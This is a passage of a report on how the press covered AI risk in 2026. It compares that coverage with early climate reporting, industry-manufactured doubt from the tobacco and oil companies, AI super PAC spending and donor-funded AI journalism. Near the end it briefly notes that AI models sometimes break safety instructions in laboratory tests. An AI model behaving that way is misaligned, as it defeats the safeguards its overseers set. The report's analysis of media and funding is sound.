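The sample should include subscription newspapers and television, and separate news from opinion, since most of the September dismissals above are columns. Around 400 relevant stories from each period would be enough to estimate a percentage to within about five points and detect a large change after September 2026. Two people should code each story independently, and the researchers should correct the rate of agreement for chance. If 90% of stories belonged in one of two categories, coders labelling at random in those proportions would still agree 82% of the time.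 The Boykoffs' 93% agreement would then be only about three-fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

### Which fault the evidence supports

The charge that AI reporters give equal weight to unequal views has the least support. Nobody can establish it for extinction and loss of control until there is a firmer benchmark. Researchers could establish it for misuse and unreliable safeguards, but the studies above didn't measure it. The September coverage also didn't look much like climate news in 1995, since the complaint about ABC and NBC was that they had amplified one side.

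The charge that reporters trust company sources too much has more merit, since companies control so much of the evidence, although the best count of sources is from 2018. But the September coverage began with a man who had just quit in protest. If reporters rely too heavily on the movement that Torres describes, they may hear from too few kinds of expert, which is a different problem from repeating a company's message. Journalists have also exposed harms that institutions did not report themselves, including a racially skewed algorithm in American courts and the Dutch child benefits scandal.

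Of the faults of early climate news, the swing between alarm and dismissal best fits AI coverage in September 2026, although the two appeared side by side rather than in turn. Anchors led on the end of humanity while columnists called such warnings a sales pitch. The evidence consists of examples, many chosen by critics with a grievance, so it can't establish how common either was. The Fox columnist doubted that most of the media had joined the doomsayers, and blamed the volume of coverage for the sense of crisis. Volume can mislead even when every story is careful, because audiences may take a week of headlines as a sign that the danger has just grown. The new development on 8 September was one researcher's resignation, while the break-in at Hugging Face, which was far more informative about the danger, had happened months before.

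## How industry manufactured doubt about climate science

Oil, coal and electricity companies organised part of the doubt in early climate news, and some of their employees wrote down their plans. Researchers call this manufactured doubt, meaning uncertainty that people with a stake in delaying action deliberately create or exaggerate. The AI coverage of September 2026 swung between alarm and dismissal without anyone having to organise it.

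### The tobacco strategy

Naomi Oreskes, who made the first well-known count of climate abstracts, and the historian Erik Conway trace the method to the tobacco industry in their book *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). In 1953 researchers reported that painting cigarette tar on mice produced tumours. That December the heads of the big American tobacco companies met the public relations man John Hill at the Plaza Hotel in New York. In January 1954 they ran "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers and promised to pay for research. They couldn't prove that cigarettes were safe and didn't need to, because the promise sounded responsible and implied that the question was still open. "Doubt is our product," an employee of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in 1969.

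Companies begin by recruiting critics with real scientific credentials. They pay them through a foundation or think tank, so that the critics don't look like company employees. The critics then say governments should not act until scientists are certain, which on most questions they never will be. Finally, the critics or their publicists ask reporters for equal space in the name of fairness. A reporter who follows the balance norm finds this hard to refuse, because the critic is a real scientist.

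The Center for Climate Change Communication's *America Misled* (2023) traces the fossil fuel companies' strategy directly to the tobacco industry. Some of the same people took part in both campaigns. The physicist Frederick Seitz, a former president of the National Academy of Sciences, ran a medical research programme for the tobacco company R.J. Reynolds from 1979. In 1984 he helped found the George C. Marshall Institute, which by 1989 was arguing that the sun could explain the recent warming. He later promoted the Global Warming Petition Project. Oreskes and Conway think Seitz and his colleagues, all Cold War scientists, were motivated by a belief that environmental regulation was a step towards socialism, rather than by money.

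### A plan to win "balance"

Industry campaigns to cast doubt on climate science began soon after James Hansen's 1988 testimony. An Exxon memo from that period proposed to "emphasize the uncertainty" in the science, according to Senate Budget Committee testimony by Geoffrey Supran, who studies the oil industry's climate messages. In 1991 a group of coal and electricity companies set out to "reposition global warming as theory (not fact)".

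The most detailed plan dates from April 1998, four months after governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol. Joe Walker of the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's main American trade association, circulated a draft of the *Global Climate Science Communications Action Plan* (Walker, 1998). Its 13 contributors included employees of Exxon, Chevron and the electricity company Southern, and staff of the Marshall Institute and other think tanks. They defined victory partly as media coverage that "reflects balance on climate science". The table compares their proposals with the steps of the tobacco method.

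| Step | What the 1998 draft proposed |
|---|---|
| Recruit credentialed critics | Train five "independent scientists" who had not been prominent in the debate, and find up to 20 respected climate scientists for an advisory board |
| Fund intermediaries | Raise money from oil, mining, electricity and other business associations; let five advocacy groups and think tanks, the Marshall Institute among them, allocate it; spend $5 million on a new "data center" as an alternative to the IPCC |
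| Demand certainty | Teach Congress, schools and the press about uncertainties, so that politicians would question the treaty's scientific basis |
| Obtain equal space | Spend $600,000, plus advertising, on briefings for science writers in the 20 largest media markets, opinion columns, talk radio and a national television report |

The planners even considered tracking the percentage of articles that raised questions about climate science. The Boykoffs later measured balance in news stories too, but the planners wanted to increase it.

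AP's *Climate disinformation leaves lasting mark as world heats* reports that the plan leaked to the *New York Times* that year. Reporters therefore had warning, but the Boykoffs found that newspapers kept balancing the two sides in their climate coverage until at least 2002.

The document is a draft, so it establishes what the contributors wanted to do, not how much of it they paid for or carried out. They wrote that nobody knew for sure whether the climate was changing, and that "most true climate scientists" thought the science did not support Kyoto. If they believed this, they were badly wrong but not lying.

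### Luntz's advice

Frank Luntz, a Republican pollster, gave politicians similar advice in a memo that leaked during George W. Bush's first term. He wrote that voters believed there was no scientific consensus and would change their views if they came to think the question was settled. He therefore told Republicans to "continue to make the lack of scientific certainty a primary issue". Politicians who followed this advice didn't have to dispute any finding, only to say that scientists were unsure. Republic Report's *Before Rubio, Before Luntz* (2013) overstates the advice by calling it a plan to deny that warming was happening. Luntz seems to have known which way the evidence was going, because he also described the scientific debate as "closing" but "not yet closed".

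In *Frank Luntz*, a 2006 Frontline interview, Luntz confirmed that the passage was his. He said that the science had been uncertain when he wrote it, mainly in 1997 and 1998, and that he would no longer include it. This only partly excuses the memo, because it also discusses a decision on arsenic in drinking water that Bush made in November 2001. Somebody was therefore still updating it after the IPCC had attributed most of the recent warming to people. In *Testimony of Dr. Frank I. Luntz* (2019), he told Senate Democrats "It's happening" about rising seas and melting ice, and offered to help them with their climate message.

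### What Exxon's scientists projected

Exxon's own research is much better evidence than Luntz's memo or the 1998 plan that the people spreading doubt knew it was unjustified. Neither the memo nor the plan proves this. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications for forecasts of global temperature and found 16 projections in 12 documents from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of the projections, usually with academic colleagues, and had taken the other four from outside research.

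The team compared each projection with the temperatures that followed, in most cases up to 2019. Ten of the 16, or 63%, were statistically consistent with observations. Of the other six, four projected too little warming and two too much. Adjusting for differences between the assumed and actual influences on the climate raises the success rate to 75%. Some graphs and tables held several scenarios, and counting each graph or table only once, without that adjustment, gives a rate of 83%. News reports often gave these results as "63% to 83%".

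On average, the projections showed the planet warming by 0.20°C a decade, compared with 0.19°C in academic and government projections of the time. The team also scored the projections on a scale where 100% is a perfect match with observations and zero is no better than assuming no warming. Exxon's own models averaged 72% and the independent ones 69%.

Exxon's forecasts agreed with mainstream science when the company's scientists made them, and their margins of error excluded the possibility of no human-caused warming. This is more damaging than the forecasts' accuracy, which drew the headlines, because nobody at Exxon could have known in 1982 that the forecasts would come true. The scientists' middle estimate for when human-caused warming would become detectable was 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC announced a discernible human influence in 1995.

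Lee Raymond, then the chief executive, said in 1999 that climate projections rested on "completely unproven climate models, or, more often, sheer speculation". A year later he wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to "justify drastic measures". His successor, Rex Tillerson, still called the models "not competent" in 2013.

Supran and Oreskes have given expert help to some of the people suing oil companies, and have supported campaigns for investors to sell their oil company shares. They disclose both in the paper. The internal documents they used are in public archives, so a reader who distrusts them can check their work.

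### What newspaper readers saw

An earlier study, by Supran and Oreskes (2017), in *Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)*, compared the company's research with its advertorials, paid advertisements in the *New York Times* that looked like opinion pieces. In 2020 they added more advertorials. Among documents that took a position on whether people cause warming, 83% of peer-reviewed papers and 80% of internal documents acknowledged that they do. Among the advertorials of 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 72% expressed doubt. (The figure of about 80% that Skeptical Science gives for the advertorials comes from the smaller 2017 sample.)

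The 72% is 28 of 39 advertorials, a small number over 16 years. But the same company was telling specialists and newspaper readers different things, and few newspaper readers would have seen the research papers.

Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, objected that the 2017 study covered less than 3% of the available advertorials and blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil, which were separate companies until 1999. In *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*, Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered that no more than 4% of the advertorials took any position on warming, because most were about other subjects. When they widened their search to 1,448 advertisements, they reached the same conclusion.

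Swarup's point about the two companies is better. Mobil placed the advertorials in the study that predate the merger, while the internal research was mostly Exxon's. Mobil wasn't contradicting itself if its advertisements disagreed with a competitor's scientists. Supran and Oreskes reply with a 1983 Mobil report, which shows that Mobil already knew burning fossil fuels might warm the planet by several degrees Fahrenheit within a century, though it knew less than Exxon did. Their argument is stronger for the years after 1999, when the merged company had Exxon's research and kept publishing doubts about climate science. Swarup also cited a critical review by Kimberly Neuendorf of Cleveland State University, done "at ExxonMobil's request". According to Supran and Oreskes, he didn't mention that the company had paid her.

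### ExxonMobil's reply

When the 2023 study appeared, Exxon spokesman Todd Spitler said that people who talk about how "Exxon Knew" are "wrong in their conclusions". He argued that the company's understanding developed along with that of other scientists (Borenstein and Bussewitz, 2023, *Exxon scientists knew almost exactly how bad climate change would be*). He accused critics of recasting "well intended, internal policy debates as an attempted company disinformation campaign". He also told Scientific American that Exxon had made more than 50 peer-reviewed papers publicly available.

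Spitler is right that Exxon did not hide its science from other scientists, since five of the 12 documents with projections were peer-reviewed papers. But if the company's understanding kept up with the field, as he argues, its chief executives were publicly describing a state of knowledge that their own scientists had moved past.

Courts have not settled whether ExxonMobil misled the public about climate science. *Exxon accurately predicted global warming from 1970s* notes that the company won a 2019 trial in New York. That case was about what Exxon had told investors about the future cost of climate rules, so the verdict doesn't clear the company of misleading the public. In 2006, by contrast, a federal judge found that cigarette companies had deceived the public for decades. A reporter can state the tobacco deception as a court's finding, but should attribute the claim about ExxonMobil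 to the researchers who make it.

### How much difference the campaign made

The documents are good evidence of what companies planned and knew, but how far the companies changed the news or the law is an inference. Newspapers were already balancing opposing views by 1990, after Exxon's first memos but eight years before the API's plan. The API's planners thought they were losing. They quoted Tom Wathen, an environmental campaigner, who had written after Kyoto that most stories no longer presented warming as "just a theory". The Boykoffs' count suggests that Wathen was too optimistic, but the API team apparently believed him.

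The 1998 plan is also hard to blame for America's rejection of Kyoto. In July 1997 the Senate had already voted 95–0 against any treaty that spared developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Those objections were about fairness and cost, which senators could raise without doubting the science. Industry had lobbied on cost too, so companies may still have influenced the vote. The planners had a survey of 1,100 "informed Americans", in which 58% became more likely to oppose Kyoto on hearing that some scientists thought there was too little evidence that humans were causing climate change. But the survey measured people's response to a single sentence that nobody contradicted, not the effect of a campaign.

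Even without industry's help, the norm of balance and scientists' own caution would have led journalists to write some "scientists are divided" stories. In 1989 the journal *Science* ran an article headed "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat", about climate researchers who thought Hansen had claimed too much too soon. Scientists did disagree that year over whether they had detected human-caused warming, and a reporter who said so was correct. Exxon's researchers were cautious as well. Of the 17 internal documents that took a position on how serious warming would be, eight both acknowledged the danger and expressed doubt about it. Supran and Oreskes accept that Mobil's mention of "considerable scientific uncertainty" about the effects was fair in 1983. Ideology mattered too, since people who detested regulation, as Seitz did, might well have attacked the science without being paid.

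Companies could exploit uncertainty about climate science because it was partly real. Scientists were already cautious and reporters already tried to be fair, so it is very difficult to say how many stories would have been different without the companies' influence.

### Four tests for manufactured doubt

It also makes the accusation easy to misuse against anyone who doubts an alarming claim. A reporter should look for evidence of four things before making it:

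1. Researchers had already established the finding when the company or group disputed it.
2. The people disputing it, or those paying them, privately knew that the finding was sound.
3. They publicly denied it, or said that scientists didn't know, and did more than argue about what governments should do.
4. They concealed who was paying for the denial.

Almost no climate document passes all four tests on its own. In 2005 Raymond said on television that the science could not yet determine whether people were causing the warming. The IPCC had attributed most of it to people four years earlier, and his own scientists had long expected it, but he was speaking openly as ExxonMobil's chief executive. The API's plan to present scientists as "independent" while industry paid for their training and publicity comes closest to concealed funding, though its text doesn't show what the planners privately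 believed. Randy Randol helped write the plan while working for Exxon, whose scientists had been telling managers about warming for two decades, but nothing in the plan shows whether he had read their reports.

A scientist who takes oil money and sincerely disbelieves in human-caused warming isn't manufacturing doubt, though the scientist may be wrong and reporters should disclose the money. An oil company that argues under its own name that a carbon tax would cost too much isn't manufacturing doubt either.

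## Whether anyone manufactures doubt, or alarm, about AI

Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute think tank, asked early on whether the tobacco industry's method would spread to AI. His paper *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool* (2018) distinguishes intellectual scepticism, which aims to understand a subject better, from politicised scepticism, which people voice in public for another purpose, such as avoiding regulation, though the same statement can serve both purposes.

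Baum expected politicised scepticism wherever a product is both risky and profitable, because regulation then threatens the profits. Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, seemed to fit, since some of the world's largest corporations were working on related technology. He thought a campaign of doubt about it could succeed more easily than those about tobacco and oil, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist and many of the experts best placed to judge its danger would also be building it. Baum compared relying on those experts to asking the agronomists who grow tobacco whether it causes cancer.

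Baum found only hints of a campaign to manufacture doubt about AI risk. Sceptics weren't buying advertisements and mostly weren't attacking the scholars they disagreed with. He cites a survey of 45 projects to build artificial general intelligence, in which only two dismissed the risks. Some AI researchers seemed to be protecting their field's reputation, because earlier hype had cost it funding. Baum also discussed the psychologist Steven Pinker as a possible case, but acknowledged that nobody had documented Pinker's motives. The same difficulty affects every case, because Baum's distinction depends on a person's purpose, which reporters usually can't see.

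Naomi Oreskes, the historian who traced climate denial to the tobacco industry, discussed AI on the podcast Your Undivided Attention, in the 2025 episode *Weaponizing Uncertainty: How Tech is Recycling Big Tobacco's Playbook*. Tristan Harris, one of the hosts, recalled that OpenAI had answered departing employees' safety concerds by saying it believed in a science-based approach to AI risk. He took this as an attempt to portray the critics as living in science fiction. Oreskes said the phrase made her nervous because it could be an excuse to delay regulation, but that she would need to know who was using it and what they meant. She was much firmer about lobbying, and called the way parts of the industry were resisting regulation "really scary and really bad".

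She also said she first became suspicious of the climate contrarians because they raised technical questions in the *Wall Street Journal* and *Fortune*, where climate scientists wouldn't normally settle them. That clue doesn't help much with AI, because people on every side argue in blog posts, in podcasts and on X.

### Two networks and their money

A reporter can learn more by applying the four tests for manufactured doubt: an established finding, private knowledge that the finding is sound, public denial of it, and a concealed funder. The industry's political spending is the obvious place to apply them.

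Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. The figures in the table come from *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), and *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026).

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
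| Known donors | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna | Anthropic ($40 million to the nonprofit arm); its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Nonprofit arm | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores, a New York legislator, co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law that requires AI developers to publish information about their safeguards. According to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an early advertisement against him argued that such laws would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". Someone could believe that and still accept everything researchers have found about AI's dangers. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned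 on AI safety.

Most of the networks' advertising reportedly didn't mention AI. A forum post, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending*, describes advertisements about healthcare, the cost of living and corruption. Voters may resent a technology lobby that campaigns on healthcare, but its healthcare advertisements can't make them doubt AI research.

Tobacco companies asked for more research before anyone regulated them. Josh Vlasto, who helps run Leading the Future, told CNBC that lawmakers needed to find the right regulatory structure "now and urgently". Acting quickly would serve his donors, because a national law could cancel stricter state laws, but he was not asking legislators to wait for more research.

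Campaign finance reformers also compare AI with oil. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors, and says they are following "Big Oil" and "Big Pharma". The comparison fairly describes the spending, but the total combines Anthropic's money with that of investors who want lighter rules, so it doesn't measure either side's campaign.

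Gage calculated after the election that Leading the Future and its allies had spent $27.9 million on races, while safety groups and populist opponents of the industry had spent $44.4 million. The populist groups' donors include teachers' unions, and many of them worry more about who controls AI than about extinction. Still, this election doesn't fit the usual picture of a rich industry drowning out its critics. Gage relied on a tracker from Transformer, Shakeel Hashim's newsletter. Transformer has ties to safety donors, but its tracker uses public filings that anybody can check.

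### Hidden sponsors

The best evidence of concealment concerns Build American AI, a nonprofit that grew out of a super PAC. Unlike the super PAC, it doesn't have to disclose its donors, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). According to Obsolete, a newsletter by the journalist Garrison Lovely, the group later offered money to Taylor Lorenz, who reports on influencers and politics, to promote a message about the dangers of Chinese AI. She exposed the campaign in WIRED in May 2026.

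The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) accuses the group of spreading its message through influencers on TikTok and Instagram who didn't disclose the sponsor. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against big technology companies, and its headline claims more than the public record supports. FOMO Daily's *AI money is moving from the lab to the voter’s feed* reports that OpenAI told WIRED it had no affiliation with Leading the Future or Build American AI and had given them nothing, and that Palantir said it hadn't contributed either. A reporter can say that OpenAI's president finances Leading the Future, but this evidence doesn't support saying that OpenAI does.

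This campaign meets only the test of concealment. It spread alarm about China, possibly to weaken support for regulation at home, but the influencers didn't deny any finding about the dangers of AI.

*The Influence Machine*, a little-known newsletter, alleges that more than a third of the articles on a synthetic news site read like paid advocacy. An investigator named Johnston traced the site to political consultants connected to Leading the Future's network, but this doesn't establish that the network ordered or paid for the site.

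Two White House officials with backgrounds in technology investing came closer to public denial. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* reports that David Sacks declared "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and Sriram Krishnan said the notion of imminent AGI was "effectively proven wrong". They claimed far more certainty than the evidence allowed. But researchers had never established that AGI was imminent, both men spoke under their own names, and nobody has shown that they privately believed otherwise.

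### What AI companies may know

The case against Exxon became much stronger once researchers could compare its internal projections with its executives' speeches. Nobody seems to have published comparable evidence about an AI company, such as a private forecast of catastrophe from a firm that was telling the public not to worry.

The nearest evidence is complaints that OpenAI didn't want to publish some research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish work on the risks of AGI. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research, said when he left that it had become hard to publish on all the topics important to him. Later Tom Cunningham, a data scientist, wrote in a parting message that the economic research team was more or less working as OpenAI's advocacy arm. Gizmodo, summarising a WIRED investigation, reported that the company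 had become more guarded about negative findings, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. OpenAI responded that its research covers both the economic benefits and disruptions AI may bring, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

If Cunningham is right, OpenAI kept useful findings about jobs from the public. That would be a serious failing, but withholding a study is different from denying its results, and a study of employment has little bearing on whether AI could kill everyone.

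Because AI companies control their safety data, it is very hard for outsiders to check what the companies privately know. Outsiders can't see the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment, for example, and they can't tell a company that has a damning internal forecast from one that doesn't.

Money can also influence which subjects academics study, even if the donor never interferes with the results. In 2018, Baum noted accusations that technology corporations were using their wealth to influence universities and think tanks, but he left open whether they were true. OpenAI publicises its support for the Knight Lab, a media technology group at Northwestern University, but a grant for exploring the future of journalism isn't evidence that the company buys convenient findings about AI risk. To test whether it does, researchers would have to compare the results of company-funded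 and independent studies of the same question.

### Executives who predict disaster

AI differs most from oil and tobacco in what the chief executives say. Exxon's chief executive belittled climate projections, whereas Sam Altman of OpenAI said in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and in 2023 that the bad case was "lights out for all of us", according to Capital Brief. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all said publicly that AI could lead to human extinction, as Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* points out, so it's hard to accuse them of hiding that danger.

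The warnings don't fully clear the industry of manufacturing doubt. An executive can speak freely about extinction in general and still hide an embarrassing test result or fight a particular law. OpenAI's president, for example, helps finance the campaign against state regulation. In October 2026 Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Investors and suppliers may also have more reason than developers to play down the danger. Jensen Huang, who put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero, sells AI chips. But his financial interest is public, and most experts would also consider that outcome very unlikely.

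Baum had also foreseen that AI companies might express concern about their own technology to look responsible and avoid regulation, much as polluters advertise themselves as environmentally friendly. Many critics now believe this has happened.

### Alarm as a sales pitch

The computer scientist Cal Newport calls the executives' warnings "doom trolling", and told PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026) that they mislead the public. Kayser-Bril, who works for the research and campaign group AlgorithmWatch, makes the same charge. He argues that tobacco companies asked for more research on a present harm, while AI companies direct attention to a future one. This makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor, he says, and makes the companies seem to be the only ones able to control what they have made.

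His evidence is mostly about timing. Official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 listed AI risks without mentioning the collapse of society. In March 2023, while European governments were negotiating the AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the language of the extinction statement and praised the companies' voluntary rules. A few months later she was pushing to weaken the Act.

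The sequence is real, but ChatGPT's release in November 2022 could explain much of it, since the chatbot alarmed many people who had nothing to sell. The failed moratorium is also ambiguous. A sincere executive might refuse to stop alone for fear of falling behind rivals, although refusing does show how little the executive would sacrifice to act on the warning. Kayser-Bril doubts there was a secret meeting. He thinks executives more likely noticed how well the story worked, but this is a guess about their motives.

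Evidence from another critic of AI alarm, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, undermines his account. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, she blames the rationalist and effective altruist movements for the panic. She quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, boasting that its ideas had clearly influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, posted there in its early days. This suggests, as Evan Hubinger's early warnings do, that the fears came before the products, though the companies may still find those fears useful now.

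The same four tests apply to alarm. Someone manufactures alarm if researchers have established that the danger is slight and that person privately knows this, raises the alarm anyway and hides who is paying. Nobody has established that the danger is slight, and no known document shows an executive privately dismissing the risk. The claim that people deliberately fabricate alarm about AI is therefore no better supported than the claim that they deliberately fabricate doubt.

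### Shaping the rules

The claim that companies use alarm to shape regulation is easier to document, at least in part, because Anthropic openly pays to influence the rules. The company barred Public First Action from spending its gifts on elections, according to Sledge. But a gift that covers the group's other costs still frees other donors' money for campaigns.

Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported in June that $20 million of the total had come from Anthropic. The other $60 million came from other donors. Public First Action and Build American AI have the same legal form, which allows both to keep donors' names private, so an objection to secrecy in one network applies to the other as well.

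Reporters can only guess whether Anthropic wants regulation because it fears AI or because it could bear the cost more easily than smaller rivals. They can learn something by reading a bill that Anthropic supports and listing which duties the company already fulfils and which would cost it money. Support for rules that would hurt Anthropic would be evidence that it is sincere.

### Who funds the warnings

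Philanthropists have paid for much of the work on catastrophic AI risk. Weiss-Blatt names the largest funders of the two movements as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive later convicted of fraud. She says effective altruist donors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI safety. The Future of Life Institute, which lobbies for strict regulation, received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021. Weiss-Blatt asks journalists to say who is giving a warning, what ideas shaped it and who pays for the work. These questions are equally worth asking when someone offers reassurance.

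Critics sometimes inflate the sums. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that donors around Moskovitz's foundation, Coefficient Giving, had spent $5.9 billion, and the *New York Post* cited the figure as evidence that "doomers" were spending a fortune. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls this deceptive. The foundation also funds work such as global health, so its total giving is a poor measure of spending on AI. The Bull Moose report put donations to candidates, political groups and AI safety organisations at $611 million, about a tenth as much. The *Post* article also quoted an attack on the "huge ecosystem pushing AI doomerism" by Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, a group that doesn't name its own donors.

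Some of this money reaches newsrooms through the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Hashim's employer. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient Giving, the Future of Life Institute and an effective altruist fund among its donors, and Transformer among its projects. Tarbell pays early-career reporters to work at established outlets. Roush (2025), in *How AI coverage has been funded by AI critics*, reports that OpenAI complained privately to NBC News about an article by one of these reporters. The article covered accusations that OpenAI was using legal tactics to silence critics, including the Future of Life Institute, one of Tarbell's donors.

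NBC disclosed the connection to readers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, told the newspaper that the centre "maintains strict editorial independence from all funders and donors". On its website, the centre promises to select fellows for "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media told Semafor, which had briefly hosted a fellow itself, that the outlets' own editors direct the fellows (*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). OpenAI declined to comment to Semafor.

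Donors can influence the news by paying for AI reporters, which leads to more AI stories. Tarbell would presumably say that increasing AI coverage is its purpose. No evidence here shows a donor changing an article. Readers can judge a story better if the outlet discloses the funding, as NBC did.

OpenAI pays for journalism as well. It gave $5 million to support local news in 2023 and joined Microsoft in backing a $10 million programme for big-city newspapers in 2024, as Nieman Lab (2024) reported. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) disclosed that Axios has an agreement with OpenAI that helps fund its expansion into new cities. Much of this money helps newsrooms use AI. Tarbell pays people to report on AI, so it has a more direct effect on what readers learn about AI risk. But an editor who depends on OpenAI's money has a reason to avoid offending the company.

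### When the accusation replaces the argument

Calling someone a merchant of doubt implies that the truth is known and that the person is hiding it. Nobody has established how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, so a campaigner who uses the phrase against a sceptic is assuming the answer, as is a sceptic who dismisses every warning as marketing. So many people who understand AI have worked for an AI company or taken money from a safety donor that a reporter who disqualified everyone with a stake would have very few experts left to interview.

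Baum's follow-up paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, shows how the tobacco comparison can mislead. He proposes damaging the reputations of people who spread misinformation, and suggests legal requirements like those a court imposed on the cigarette companies. He also wants the media to avoid debates about whether the misinformation might be correct. These measures require knowing which claims are false, yet Baum had written that same year that there was no consensus on superintelligence and that the sceptics might be right. His other proposal, to build a consensus among experts and then publicise it, has to come first.

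The accusation could be fair on a narrower subject, such as whether AI models break safety instructions. Researchers have established that they sometimes do in laboratory tests. If a company had transcripts of its own models doing so, and secretly paid a professor to tell reporters that it never happens, the company would meet all four tests.

### Records that would help

Build American AI and Public First Action could publish their donors' names, their contracts with influencers and the instructions that came with the money. Campaign Legal Center wants the law to require more disclosure of this kind. Tarbell and OpenAI could publish their grant agreements with newsrooms, and outlets could record any complaint a funder makes about a story.

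The most revealing records would be AI companies' dated internal estimates of catastrophic risk and a list of the studies they decided not to publish. These could show whether executives were concealing a danger they privately thought much greater than they admitted, or raising alarm about one they privately thought negligible. Private estimates close to the public ones would count against both accusations. Reporters may have to wait a long time for this evidence, though. Exxon made its first projections more than four decades before anyone systematically checked them.

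## How newsrooms stopped staging climate debates

Editors could stop staging debates about the cause of warming once they decided that the question was settled. They didn't have to prove that anyone was manufacturing doubt. Between 2011 and 2019, several large news organisations in Britain and the United States said publicly or told their staff that the question was settled, though most of them ruled out less than their critics have supposed.

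### The BBC asks a geneticist

In 2010 the BBC Trust, which then oversaw the BBC, asked the geneticist Steve Jones to examine the broadcaster's science coverage. In the resulting *Review of impartiality and accuracy of the BBC’s coverage of science* (2011), Jones called the coverage very good overall. His main complaint was that the BBC applied its impartiality guidelines too rigidly and gave "undue attention to marginal opinion" on subjects such as vaccines, genetically modified crops and global warming. When an inquiry in 2010 upheld the honesty of the climate researchers whose emails hackers had released, the BBC's *Newsnight* let a prominent climate change denier speak first, last and longest, although the inquiry had dismissed his claims.

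Jones didn't want to ban anyone. He thought scientists were still unsure how fast and how far temperatures would rise, and that policy was a legitimate subject for debate. He thought even the Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group that casts doubt on man-made warming, should have a voice in that debate. The Trust agreed with him that programmes should not give opinion and evidence equal weight.

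Several BBC editors objected. Ceri Thomas, who edited the radio programme *Today*, argued that if scientific orthodoxy is right, it should withstand its critics. He was assuming that the better-informed guest wins a broadcast argument, but the BBC's environment analyst had told Jones that politicians and paid pundits were much better debaters than scientists. Helen Boaden, the director of BBC News, had a stronger point. When she covered HIV in Africa, some local people blamed witchcraft, and their belief was part of the story. But a reporter can describe a belief without presenting it as a rival explanation of the disease.

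Some of the people Jones interviewed suggested exempting science from a strict reading of the guidelines. He decided against it, because opponents of vaccines or climate science could then say that the BBC had declared itself unwilling to hear criticism.

Researchers at Imperial College London, who analysed BBC programmes for the review, also found that three-quarters of broadcast news items about research covered work that an institution had promoted in a press release. Only a minority of the coverage included any cautionary comment about the scientific claims. A newsroom that stops inviting climate deniers therefore still has to question scientists about their claims.

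### A test for letters

The *Los Angeles Times* applied the idea to its letters page. In October 2013 its letters editor, Paul Thornton, disclosed that the newspaper did not print letters claiming "there's no sign humans have caused climate change". Thornton (2013) wrote in *On letters from climate-change deniers* that he tried to keep factual errors off the page, and that this claim was a factual error, not an opinion. He said he was no scientist and had to rely on experts, and cited the IPCC's recent finding that it was 95% certain of the human role in climate change. Readers could still argue about "what this evidence means for us".

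According to The Washington Times (2013), sceptics replied that they had no objection to the policy as written, since nobody serious denies that people affect the climate by, for example, cutting down forests. Under that wording, a letter that blamed the sun for nearly all recent warming might have been accepted. Physics Today's *At what point does climate opinion insult climate fact?* (2013) also noted that the policy's scope was open to interpretation. An editor who refuses letters on factual grounds has to specify exactly which claim is ruled out.

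Other large newspapers did not follow. *Climate Denial Letters In Top US Newspapers* (2013), by the liberal watchdog group Media Matters, counted only 14 letters denying man-made climate change in four of them, including the *New York Times* and *USA Today*, over most of that year.

### Lord Lawson's interview

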